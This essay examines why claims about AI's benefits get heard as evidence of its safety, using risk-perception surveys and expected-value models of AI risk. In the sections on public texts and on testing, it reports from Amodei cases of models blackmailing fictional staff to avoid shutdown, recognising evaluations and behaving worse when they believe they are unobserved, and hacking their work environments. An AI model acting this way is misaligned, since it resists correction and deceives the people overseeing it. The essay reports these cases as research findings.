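# Why people hear claims about AI benefits as evidence that AI is safe

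## What a benefit claim says and what a safety claim says

How much good a technology could do and how likely it is to cause a disaster are different questions. Psychologists have asked people to rate the benefits and risks of technologies since 1978, and have often found that people who think a technology is more beneficial tend to think it is less risky. Much of that research concerns things like nuclear power, pesticides and food preservatives, but it may also help to explain why, when one person says that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control, another replies that it will cure cancer.

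The reply is a benefit claim, a statement about how much good a technology does or could do. A safety claim is a statement that serious harm from the technology is unlikely or would stay limited, and the second speaker has not made one. An AI system could both cure cancer and escape human control. Yet people can treat a benefit claim like this one as an answer about risk, a mistake called conflation.

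### Three questions in one argument

The exchange is simplified, but its parts were easy to find in the news in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors in the company's stock-market flotation that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and doctors called the timeline impossible. They were disputing a benefit claim, and the chance of AI escaping control is the same whoever is right.

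Other people were making safety claims. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). US President Donald Trump called the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Both statements may be wrong, but they directly dispute the warning. Trump also said that the United States must not lose an AI race with China. That is a reason to press ahead with AI, and it could hold even if the warnings were sound.

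So someone making this kind of argument can confuse three questions: how good the result would be if things went well, how likely a catastrophe is (meaning very large, hard-to-reverse harm, up to human extinction), and whether the work should go ahead.

A single sentence can make both a benefit claim and a safety claim. The Russian radio station Говорит Москва, in *Илон Маск рассказал о возможности ИИ вылечить все болезни в будущем*, quoted Elon Musk telling Tesla shareholders that AI could deal with practically all human diseases in any favourable scenario, which he thought was the most likely kind. The cures depend on things going well. Only the remark about likelihood bears on safety, and it is a weak safety claim because a favourable outcome can be the most likely one and still leave a one-in-three chance of disaster.

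The same person can have high hopes for AI and also fear it. Two months before the cancer forecast, Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, as RTL Today reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI experts signed, places reducing that risk alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war. A person could sign it and still expect every cure that Musk promises.

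### How much risk a benefit can justify

Whether to go ahead depends on the other two answers together, and some simple arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let p be the chance that proceeding ends in catastrophe, B the gain if it does not, and L the loss if it does, with B and L in the same units. Not proceeding counts as zero. The expected value of proceeding, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, is then (1−p)B − pL. It is positive when

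(1−p)B > pL.

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B+L), and so

p < B/(B+L).

The right-hand side is a threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which proceeding still breaks even. If B is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 10/1000, or 1%. If somebody then shows convincingly that the gain would be twice as large, B becomes 20 and the threshold rises to 20/1010, or about 2%, but p does not change.

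For someone who puts p at 1.5%, proceeding has an expected value of about −5 if B is 10 and about +5 if B is 20. Learning that the benefit is larger should change that person's mind about going ahead, but it gives them no reason to think catastrophe is less likely. "It will cure cancer" can therefore be a fair reply to "we should stop", but it doesn't address the concern that AI might escape human control.

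Some people's estimates of p are well above these thresholds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within the next decade, which Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites as part of a wave of alarm that Franzen does not share. With p at 10% and L at 990, B would have to exceed 110 before proceeding broke even, eleven times the gain in the first example. (Hubinger was estimating the danger from AI as a whole and not from one decision, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

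The model leaves out a good deal. Doubling B nearly doubles the threshold only when B is small compared with L. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and doubling B raises it to 67%. The model also assumes that the alternative has a value of zero. If another country would build the same system anyway, holding back would not remove the danger, so what matters is how much danger proceeding adds. Trump's point about China applies here. Some people would reject the whole calculation when extinction is at stake. In the 1980s Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, listed among their field's open questions whether some kinds of risk are unacceptable whatever their benefits. A benefit can also lower p when it is itself a defence against the harm.

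Psychologists use a similar formula to describe what people actually do. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes a model in which a person's willingness to take a risk equals perceived benefit minus b times perceived risk, where b is their attitude to risk. Benefit and risk are separate terms here too, so raising the perceived benefit should make a person more willing to go ahead even if the perceived risk stays the same.

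### Perceived risk, perceived benefit and correlation

Perceived risk and perceived benefit are people's own ratings of how risky and how beneficial something is, usually on a numbered scale, and are different from the p and B in the formula. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that experts' judgments of "risk" closely follow estimates of annual deaths. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their ratings of "risk" also depend on whether a thing could kill many people at once or threaten future generations. A one-point fall on a risk scale is therefore hard to translate into a change in the probability of any particular harm.

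Researchers try to keep the two ratings clean. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people online and had some rate the benefits of 30 activities and technologies and the others rate the risks. They told the benefit group to leave the costs out: swimmers sometimes drown, but that was not to count against swimming. They told the risk group to consider the risk of dying and not to subtract the benefits. The instructions guard against a net evaluation, an overall verdict of benefits minus risks that a person gives in answer to a question about only one of them. Each participant gave the lowest item on the list a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Six of the items came out like this:

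| Item | Average benefit rating | Average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 62 | 20 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |

A correlation coefficient, written r, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings move together. At +1, the paired ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they fall exactly on a descending one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. For the first four items, the average benefit and the average risk are both about 43. Vaccinations are 27 points above average for benefit and 23 below for risk, while handguns are 17 below for benefit and 34 above for risk. To find r, we multiply the two distances for each item, add up the products, and scale the total to fall between −1 and +1. Every product here is negative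 because each item is above average on one rating and below average on the other, and r comes to −0.87.

Nuclear power and food colouring don't fit the pattern. Participants rated nuclear power high on both scales and food colouring low on both, so their products are positive, and r weakens to −0.31 when all six items are included. A correlation across a list of technologies therefore depends heavily on which ones are chosen. It describes only that list and doesn't show what causes what.

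A researcher can also calculate the correlation across people for a single technology, rather than across many technologies, and this matters more for a debate about one technology. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of mobile phones. If people who like the phones rate them higher on benefit and lower on risk than people who do not, the correlation across people will be negative.

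People tend to rate a thing as less risky the more beneficial they think it is, and as less beneficial the riskier they think it is. This tendency is called the inverse risk–benefit judgment. Many explanations of it involve affect, the good or bad feeling that a person attaches to a thing. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues call affect a "faint whisper of emotion", much milder than fear, and invite readers to notice how quickly a feeling arrives with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". According to one of these explanations, the affect heuristic, people use that feeling to judge both risk and benefit.

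### Why a negative correlation is surprising

Calling something useful does not imply that it is safe. Finucane and colleagues point out that the benefit of roller blades is fun and the risk is a collision with a car, and that one can't infer much about either from the other. On this basis alone, one might expect the correlation between benefit and risk to be near zero.

They then give a reason to expect a positive correlation between benefit and risk. A very beneficial activity may be high or low in risk, but an activity that brings little benefit is unlikely to carry high risk, because society would have banned it or people would have given it up. For example, among four hypothetical technologies, one for each combination of high or low benefit with high or low risk, the correlation r is 0. Removing the one with low benefit and high risk raises r to +0.5, even though the benefits and risks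 of the other three haven't changed.

The sorting is imperfect, since cigarettes are still on sale. It also takes time, so the argument is weaker for a technology that is new and changing quickly than for one that has been in use for a while. But it does help make sense of something Efendic (2021) recalls in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, which is that the negative relationship in people's judgments puzzled researchers for a long time.

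The direct evidence that risk and benefit rise together in the world is weaker than the argument for it. Much of the early discussion goes back to Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 compared accident statistics with estimates of benefit for several industries and activities. According to a summary by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr concluded that the risk society accepts grows roughly with the cube of the benefit. Under that rule, doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by eight, whereas under the expected-value formula the accepted risk would only about double.

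Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that risk rises with the cube of benefit. Part of Starr's case was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. When Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of about two dollars an hour, leaving only the pay that might compensate for danger, the curve became nearly a straight line. In their best fits, risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary risks, though the second fit used only three data points. The estimated benefit of electricity was about $1,000 or about $100 a person, depending on the method. Otway and Cohen concluded that a simple mathematical law was unlikely, but accepted that benefit and risk have some relationship.

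Those fitted curves all slope upwards, as expected, but they rest on so few points and so many assumptions that they add little support. It is safer to say only that, among technologies in use, risk and benefit should be unrelated or rise together. A clear negative correlation in people's ratings therefore needs further explanation.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that promises of cures and abundance succeed as replies to warnings about AI partly because of inverse risk–benefit judgment. Under this hypothesis, a listener hears a benefit claim, comes to think AI is more beneficial, and therefore thinks catastrophe is less likely, even though the claim didn't mention catastrophe. This last step is called spillover, a change in a judgment that the message did not address.

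If people hear claims about AI's benefits as evidence that AI is safe, reading about those benefits should lower their estimates of its risk. Finucane and colleagues state the rival prediction for technologies in general. They argue that a text about benefits alone gives readers no information about risk, so their risk ratings should stay the same. A framing experiment can test this by randomly assigning people to read differently slanted texts and comparing their later answers. If people who have read about AI's benefits give the same estimates of catastrophic risk as people who have not, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for AI, however well it holds for food preservatives.

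Alternatively, support for going ahead might rise while the estimates stay the same. Those listeners would be doing what the threshold formula recommends, and the reply about cancer would have persuaded them without any confusion on their part. A benefit claim might also lower ratings of AI's general riskiness, which may reflect worries about jobs or privacy, without changing beliefs about extinction.

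People may also differ in how they relate risk to benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983), who sorted people by how they judged a range of hazards. One group saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and vice versa. Another readily rated some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. If most of the audience for arguments about AI resembled the second group, conflation of benefit with safety would be a minor part of the explanation.

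A negative correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk in a survey about AI would not be enough to support the hypothesis. Someone who trusts AI companies might expect both more cures and fewer disasters because of that trust, without inferring one from the other.

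## When arguments from cures and abundance do answer arguments about catastrophe

A listener can reasonably move from a claim about AI's benefits to a claim about its safety when a further premise connects the two. The speaker may state that premise or take it for granted. Five such premises come up in arguments about AI: a large enough benefit justifies more risk; AI will reduce other dangers; capable AI will help make AI safe; products on sale have already passed some kind of test; and the AI that brings the benefits will be under human control. Some well-known texts about cures and abundance rely on one or more of these. Others argue for safety on grounds unrelated to benefits.

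### What the public texts claim about risk

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, argues that AI can improve everything people care about, but he also answers the warnings one by one, starting with whether AI will kill everybody. He writes that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology, and that it will not come alive and decide to kill humanity. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, quotes him as saying that AI has no goals because it is not alive. This is an argument about safety that doesn't depend on AI's benefits, since if he is right, an AI that cured nothing would be just as safe.

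The introduction to his firm's podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), says that the essay aimed to dispel fears about AI's risks and instead elaborates on how AI can make things better. Someone who read only that introduction would take the benefits to be the reply to the risks.

Dario Amodei has written one long essay on AI's benefits and another on its risks. The essay on benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", beginning with biology and health. In it, he says that an AI company that talks up the benefits can look as if it is trying to distract people from the downsides. When he lists what would slow down even a very intelligent AI, he notes that an aligned AI (one with the goals its makers intend) would not break laws or harm people to get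 results. If the AI is unaligned, he adds, "we're back to talking about risks".

In the second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says that the first described a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. He then goes through five kinds of danger, including AI that acts against its makers and people who use AI to build weapons. He also says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he supports this safety claim with arguments about training, monitoring and legislation.

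Amodei also responds to an argument, much like Andreessen's, that AI has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does, so there is no reason to worry about it. He replies with examples of what AI systems have already done. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Leading models from other companies often did the same. Critics object that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training might contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterwards. The experiments don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they are evidence against the idea that only a living thing could behave this way.

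In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s and quality of life to improve enormously. His first step towards this is to solve the alignment problem, so that people can robustly guarantee that AI systems act towards what humanity collectively wants over the long term. His second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't estimate how likely the first step is to succeed. He says society is resilient and will learn from its mistakes, even when some things go really wrong, but that is reassuring only about harms that leave people able to learn.

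### Trading growth and longer life against extinction

The threshold B/(B+L) rises with the benefit, but calculating it requires values for B and L. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones derives them from standard assumptions about how much people value consumption and life. He considers a single decision about whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies when it is adopted. Jones asks how large that chance can be before AI stops being worth it.

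The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering to people. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life with consumption c has a value of

7 − 1/c.

A year at today's standard of living is therefore worth 6. Jones chose the constant 7 to match a typical American valuation of about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

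The model then adds up all future years, with later ones counting for less. They shrink by 1% a year for impatience (after allowing for births) and another 1% for deaths, or 2% in all. If consumption grows at rate g, the total is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

Without AI, this is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Adopting AI is worthwhile if 341.7 times the chance of survival exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

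Infinite consumption, delivered immediately, would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, the total becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Cures make this difference because they add whole years worth nearly seven units each, while abundance adds at most one unit to a year that people would have lived anyway.

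Jones's cutoffs for other values of γ are as follows:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, a promise of cures justifies far more risk than a promise of abundance. Abundance alone can justify enormous risks if γ is close to 1, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

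In a simpler model in the same paper, the danger recurs every year the AI runs, and the best policy depends heavily on the size of the risk. With γ at 1 and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If the yearly chance is 2%, the best policy is never to start. Growth is 10% a year in both cases, so someone who knows the size of the benefit still needs a good estimate of the danger. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

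In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future counts for more. If AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. In that case, the weight given to future years falls by only 0.05% a year with AI, against 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much. This result is a poor guide to policy because it depends so heavily on a fraction of a percentage point.

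*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ at 2, both estimates are above the 4.9% risk that growth alone would justify, but well below the 29% that would be justified if AI also halves the death rate. For anyone who accepts such an estimate, the decision to go ahead may therefore depend on whether AI will cure diseases.

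Jones's 2023 model leaves out the option of waiting or paying to make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction worse, and Jones notes that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

Even when a large benefit justifies accepting a risk, there can be a strong case for reducing that risk. In the 2025 paper, Jones considers how much to spend on doing so. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios, even if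 society places no value on future generations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher cutoffs. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when

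(1−x) × 1400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. These figures are limits on what would be worth accepting under the assumptions, and Bostrom does not offer them as estimates of the danger.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive, and it gives the thousandth year of a life the same weight as the next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, though the bet is exactly fair under this simple model. His later models give extra years less weight and let safety improve over time. Under many settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until the AI is ready and then pause briefly before deploying it. He also points out that good medicine from weaker AI could be a reason to wait. If people expected ageing to slow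 by 90% within five years anyway, most of them could reasonably wait decades for a safer superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### AI as protection against other catastrophes

A dangerous AI could still reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to war, new bioweapons and other threats, which an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent. Let q₀ be the chance of catastrophe from all other causes without advanced AI, q₁ the chance with it, and p the risk from AI itself. If these dangers are independent, the total risk falls only when (1−p)(1−q₁) is greater than 1−q₀, or

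p < (q₀ − q₁)/(1 − q₁).

For example, if AI cut the other risks from 10% to 4%, its own risk would have to be below 6.25% for humanity to be safer overall. Even if AI removed the other risks completely, its own risk would have to be below 10%. The argument therefore fails for anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than all the other risks combined.

AI may also make other dangers worse. Amodei points out that the same person rarely has both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. A system that could walk anyone through making one would remove that protection. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AI reaches this level, they are more likely to rise than fall, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most patients.

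Curing cancer would save many lives without making any catastrophe less likely. It could still make AI look less risky to someone who cares only about their total chance of dying. Suppose that AI halves ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year but brings a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. Each person's chance of surviving the next 40 years is about the same as before, yet humanity now has about an 18% chance of going extinct in that time. Someone could correctly say that this AI made their own life no riskier, but that would not be evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

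### Capable AI as a safety researcher

AI might also reduce the risk from AI. Bostrom expects a burst of progress on safety once researchers have the finished system. They could test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up the work. In his model, the risk falls very quickly for weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about a year, and more slowly after that. These rates are assumptions, since he has no measurements of a finished superintelligence.

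If the assumptions hold, the probability of catastrophe, p, falls, and a claim about AI's usefulness becomes relevant to safety. But developers get the extra safety only if they pause for safety work between building the system and deploying it, so that safety can't be used to argue for deploying at once. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

The AI doing the research would also have to be trustworthy. Amodei doubts that good AI systems can always keep bad ones in check. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same flaw could appear in all of them, and some technologies may favour the attacker even when most systems are sound. AI also speeds up capability research. Amodei says that it already writes much of Anthropic's code and is substantially accelerating work on the next generation of systems. If safety and capability research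 both go twice as fast, developers reach the dangerous stage in half the time with about the same preparation.

### Passing a test before release

People usually encounter a technology's benefits through a product, and products on the market have often been through some testing. A product's benefits can therefore be some evidence that it is safe, whether or not people actually reason this way. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tests can detect and whether a bad result would have stopped the release. The same reasoning cannot apply to an AI that will cure cancer in ten years if nobody has built or tested it yet.

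Bostrom's model gives an idea of how much passing a test should lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. It assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so the average is 50%. If the system passes one test, Bayes' rule lowers the average to about 20%. A second pass lowers it to about 12%, ignoring any improvements made between tests. This is useful evidence of safety, but 12% is still a very high chance of catastrophe.

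Real tests may be weaker evidence of safety, because an AI can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A system that always behaved well in tests would pass however dangerous it was, so passing would not help its developers judge the risk.

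Once a product is on sale, its users quickly discover common faults such as bad medical advice. Years of use provide much less evidence about a catastrophe that could happen only once, because everyone using the product lives in a world where it has not happened yet.

### Benefits that assume control

Amodei's first essay and Altman's both describe what happens if the safety problem is solved, and both authors state that condition. If somebody doubts that people will be able to control AI, a speaker who replies by citing the cures without the condition is assuming the point in dispute.

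Taken literally, a flat prediction that AI *will* cure cancer implies that civilization survives long enough to run the clinical trials, so anybody who accepts the prediction must also accept that no catastrophe will come first. The speaker needs reasons to believe that too, and knowing a lot about cancer does not provide them.

Benefits that people have already received are better evidence of safety than promised benefits. If an AI has helped thousands of scientists with their work, it has presumably done roughly what most of them asked. That is some reason to expect the next version to do so too. Amodei worries that this evidence may not carry over to AI systems more powerful than humans, because they will be able to do many more things, including hiding their actions.

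### Capability as a common cause

Benefit and danger can also rise together because both come from the same capabilities. Amodei uses one definition of powerful AI in both essays, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose members are more capable than Nobel Prize winners and work far faster than people. He describes them transforming medicine in the first essay and asks what a national security adviser should fear from them in the second. Jones also writes in the 2023 paper that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are the ones in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence.

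In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Amodei reports that they have also cheated by hacking the software environments they were working in. Finding a proof and finding a flaw in software are different skills, but a system is better at both if it can work through a long problem and recover from its mistakes.

A benefit claim can therefore be a reason to think AI is *more* dangerous. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of becoming powerful enough to cure most diseases, and thinks that such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a weaker one would have none. Their overall estimate of the risk is 5%. If a scientist then convinces them that AI will certainly become that powerful, their estimate should rise to 10%, because the scientist has told them what AI will be able to do but not that it will remain under control.

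This effect is weaker for benefits that need less general ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, helps biologists but cannot plan or run a research programme. By contrast, Amodei says the advances he expects need a virtual biologist that designs its own experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

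## Surveys of many technologies

A technology's benefits can be sound evidence about its risks, and at least one sound inference leads to the conclusion that the risk is greater. Psychologists have studied how people connect the two in practice by asking them to rate long lists of activities and technologies. A 1978 survey found little relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, although researchers often credit it with discovering the inverse risk–benefit judgment, which appeared more clearly in later research.

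### From 1978 to 1994

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues designed the 1978 study to check Starr's claim about benefit and accepted risk by asking people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a group they described as generally liberal and environmentally minded.

Fox-Glassman and Weber used the same procedure in their 2013 online survey, though the original participants had sorted cards by hand. After rating either benefits or risks, every participant said whether each item's present risk was acceptable. If it was not, they said how many times safer the item would have to be. If the item was safer than necessary, they said how many times riskier it could become.

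An item's acceptable level of risk is its risk rating divided by this factor. In the 2013 version, for example, motor vehicles had a risk rating of 50. The people who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50/7.9, or 6.3.

In the 1978 survey, participants accepted more risk from technologies that were seen as more beneficial. The correlation between acceptable risk and perceived benefit was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. The threshold B/(B+L) rests on the same reasoning, that a greater benefit justifies a greater risk.

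Later surveys also found the inverse pattern. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found it with two different measures. They concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds, and that this confounding is linked to a person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology.

Psychologists later based the affect heuristic on this link with overall evaluation, but the link also has a more ordinary explanation. A person who decides that the benefits of pesticides are large and, separately, that the risks are small will also think well of pesticides. A favorable overall evaluation would therefore accompany high benefit and low risk ratings whether it shaped those ratings or resulted from them.

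### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

A survey in which people rate both the risks and the benefits of many technologies can produce three different correlations.

The correlation *across technologies* uses each item's ratings averaged over all participants, and the correlation *across people* uses different participants' ratings of a single technology. The correlation *within a person* uses one participant's ratings of the whole list. It is negative if the participant tends to rate items they consider more beneficial as less risky.

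These can differ greatly even in the same data. In the invented example below, four people rate the benefit and risk of three technologies from 1 to 7. Each cell shows the benefit rating, then the risk rating.

| Person | Vaccines | AI | Handguns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| B | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| C | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 1, 7 |
| D | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Average** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |

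The averages in the bottom row lie on a falling straight line, so the correlation between benefit and risk across technologies is −1. But in the AI column, A and B both rate AI's benefit 5, and their risk ratings are 5 and 3. C and D both rate its benefit 3, and their risk ratings are also 5 and 3. The correlation across people is therefore 0, and we can't predict how risky one of these people thinks AI is from how beneficial they think it is. The same is true of vaccines and handguns.

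The correlation within each person is −1. As A's benefit ratings fall from 7 to 5 to 3, A's risk ratings rise from 3 to 5 to 7. A may have given these ratings without inferring one from the other, just by noticing that vaccines are useful and rarely hurt anyone, while handguns kill many people.

Suppose somebody persuades C that AI is as beneficial as A thinks it is. C's benefit rating rises from 3 to 5, and if C's risk rating stays at 5, C now has the same view of AI as A. Nothing in the table suggests that C should see AI as safer, despite the two perfect negative correlations.

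Of the three correlations, the one across people is the most relevant to someone who hears a claim about AI's benefits, because that person is judging one technology rather than comparing several. It is still indirect evidence, since it compares different people at one moment, while the hypothesis is about one person changing their mind. It can also miss a real effect. People who expect AI to become very capable might rate both its benefits and its risks highly, which would push the correlation upwards even if hearing about cures made each of them less worried.

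### Repeating the surveys

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber used the original 30 items. After removing eight people who had clearly not read the instructions, they had 42 participants who rated benefits and 33 who rated risks. The correlation between benefit and risk ratings across technologies was about +0.07, not significantly different from zero.

The correlation across the full list is much weaker than the −0.87 for vaccinations, antibiotics, handguns and smoking, because many items don't fit the pattern. Participants rated surgery, police work and firefighting high in both benefit and risk, and spray cans, skiing and college football low in both. The change in participants since 1978 probably isn't the explanation, since both groups ranked the items similarly (the rank correlation between the two studies was 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk).

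The 1978 link between benefit and acceptable risk did not reappear. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.19, and neither was significant. By 2013, participants judged an item's present risk acceptable about two-thirds of the time, up from 40% in 1978. The increase may reflect real improvements in safety as well as the different sample.

A larger survey gave a very different result. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) gave a list of 64 activities to 602 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35 and analyzed the answers of 575. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third both. Across activities, average risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.85 in the group that rated both and −0.86 when the two ratings came from different people. The pattern in the averages therefore can't be due to participants trying to make their own two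 answers consistent.

The 2013 study had enough items to detect a correlation this strong, though it might have had too few to detect a weak one. If we treat its 30 items as a random sample of technologies, the 95% confidence interval around +0.07 runs from about −0.30 to +0.42, which excludes −0.85. The difference more likely comes from what was on the lists. The Swedish list included taking ecstasy and having an affair along with reading a book and getting vaccinated, and most people probably agree on which of these are good for them. The correlation was −0.92 for health-related activities, but only −0.35 for recreational activities such as watching television and playing chess, many of which have little obvious risk or benefit.

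The questions also differed. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked about benefits to society and warned participants against net evaluations. Skagerlund and colleagues asked for a personal rating from "not at all" to "extremely" risky or beneficial, which may have made net evaluations more likely.

They also calculated the correlation within each person who had rated both, and the average was −0.50. The correlation between average ratings was much stronger, at −0.85, because averaging over many participants removes most of the individual variation. Suppose differences shared by everyone account for a proportion s of the variation in a person's ratings on each scale, and the rest is individual variation that is unrelated between the two scales. The typical correlation within a person is then s times the correlation across activities. If s is 0.59, this gives 0.59 × −0.85, or −0.50.

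Shared opinions about the activities could therefore produce the whole −0.50 correlation, even if nobody's individual view of an activity's benefit was related to their individual view of its risk. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows that a correlation within a person is weak evidence that the person infers one from the other. Individual results also varied widely (standard deviation 0.33), so some participants must have shown little or no inverse relationship. Skagerlund and colleagues caution against using group averages to explain what individuals do.

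Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the 1978 study with a design better suited to studying individuals. They asked 382 people to rate both the benefits and the risks of 24 items, nine of them added to cover newer concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. They report a very strong inverse relationship between benefits and risks in the individual data, which is better evidence than a correlation between averages. But with such a varied list, a strong inverse relationship could still arise because people agree that some items are useful and safe while others are harmful and useless.

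### A replication still without results

Jason Frank and Gilad Feldman planned another replication as a registered report, in which reviewers judge the design before the researchers collect data. Chris Chambers, the psychologist who handled the submission, recommended the plan on 29 June 2022 (Chambers, 2022, *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*). Frank and Feldman do not appear to have published the results.

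Their plan is still useful because it identifies a weakness in the earlier studies. In *Reply to decision letter reviews* (2022), Frank and Feldman argue that the original design could detect only a very large correlation, because each technology counts as one data point. Recruiting more participants makes each technology's average rating more precise but doesn't add data points. One reviewer, Toby Wise, calculated that with 14 technologies, a correlation would have to be about 0.68 for the study to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

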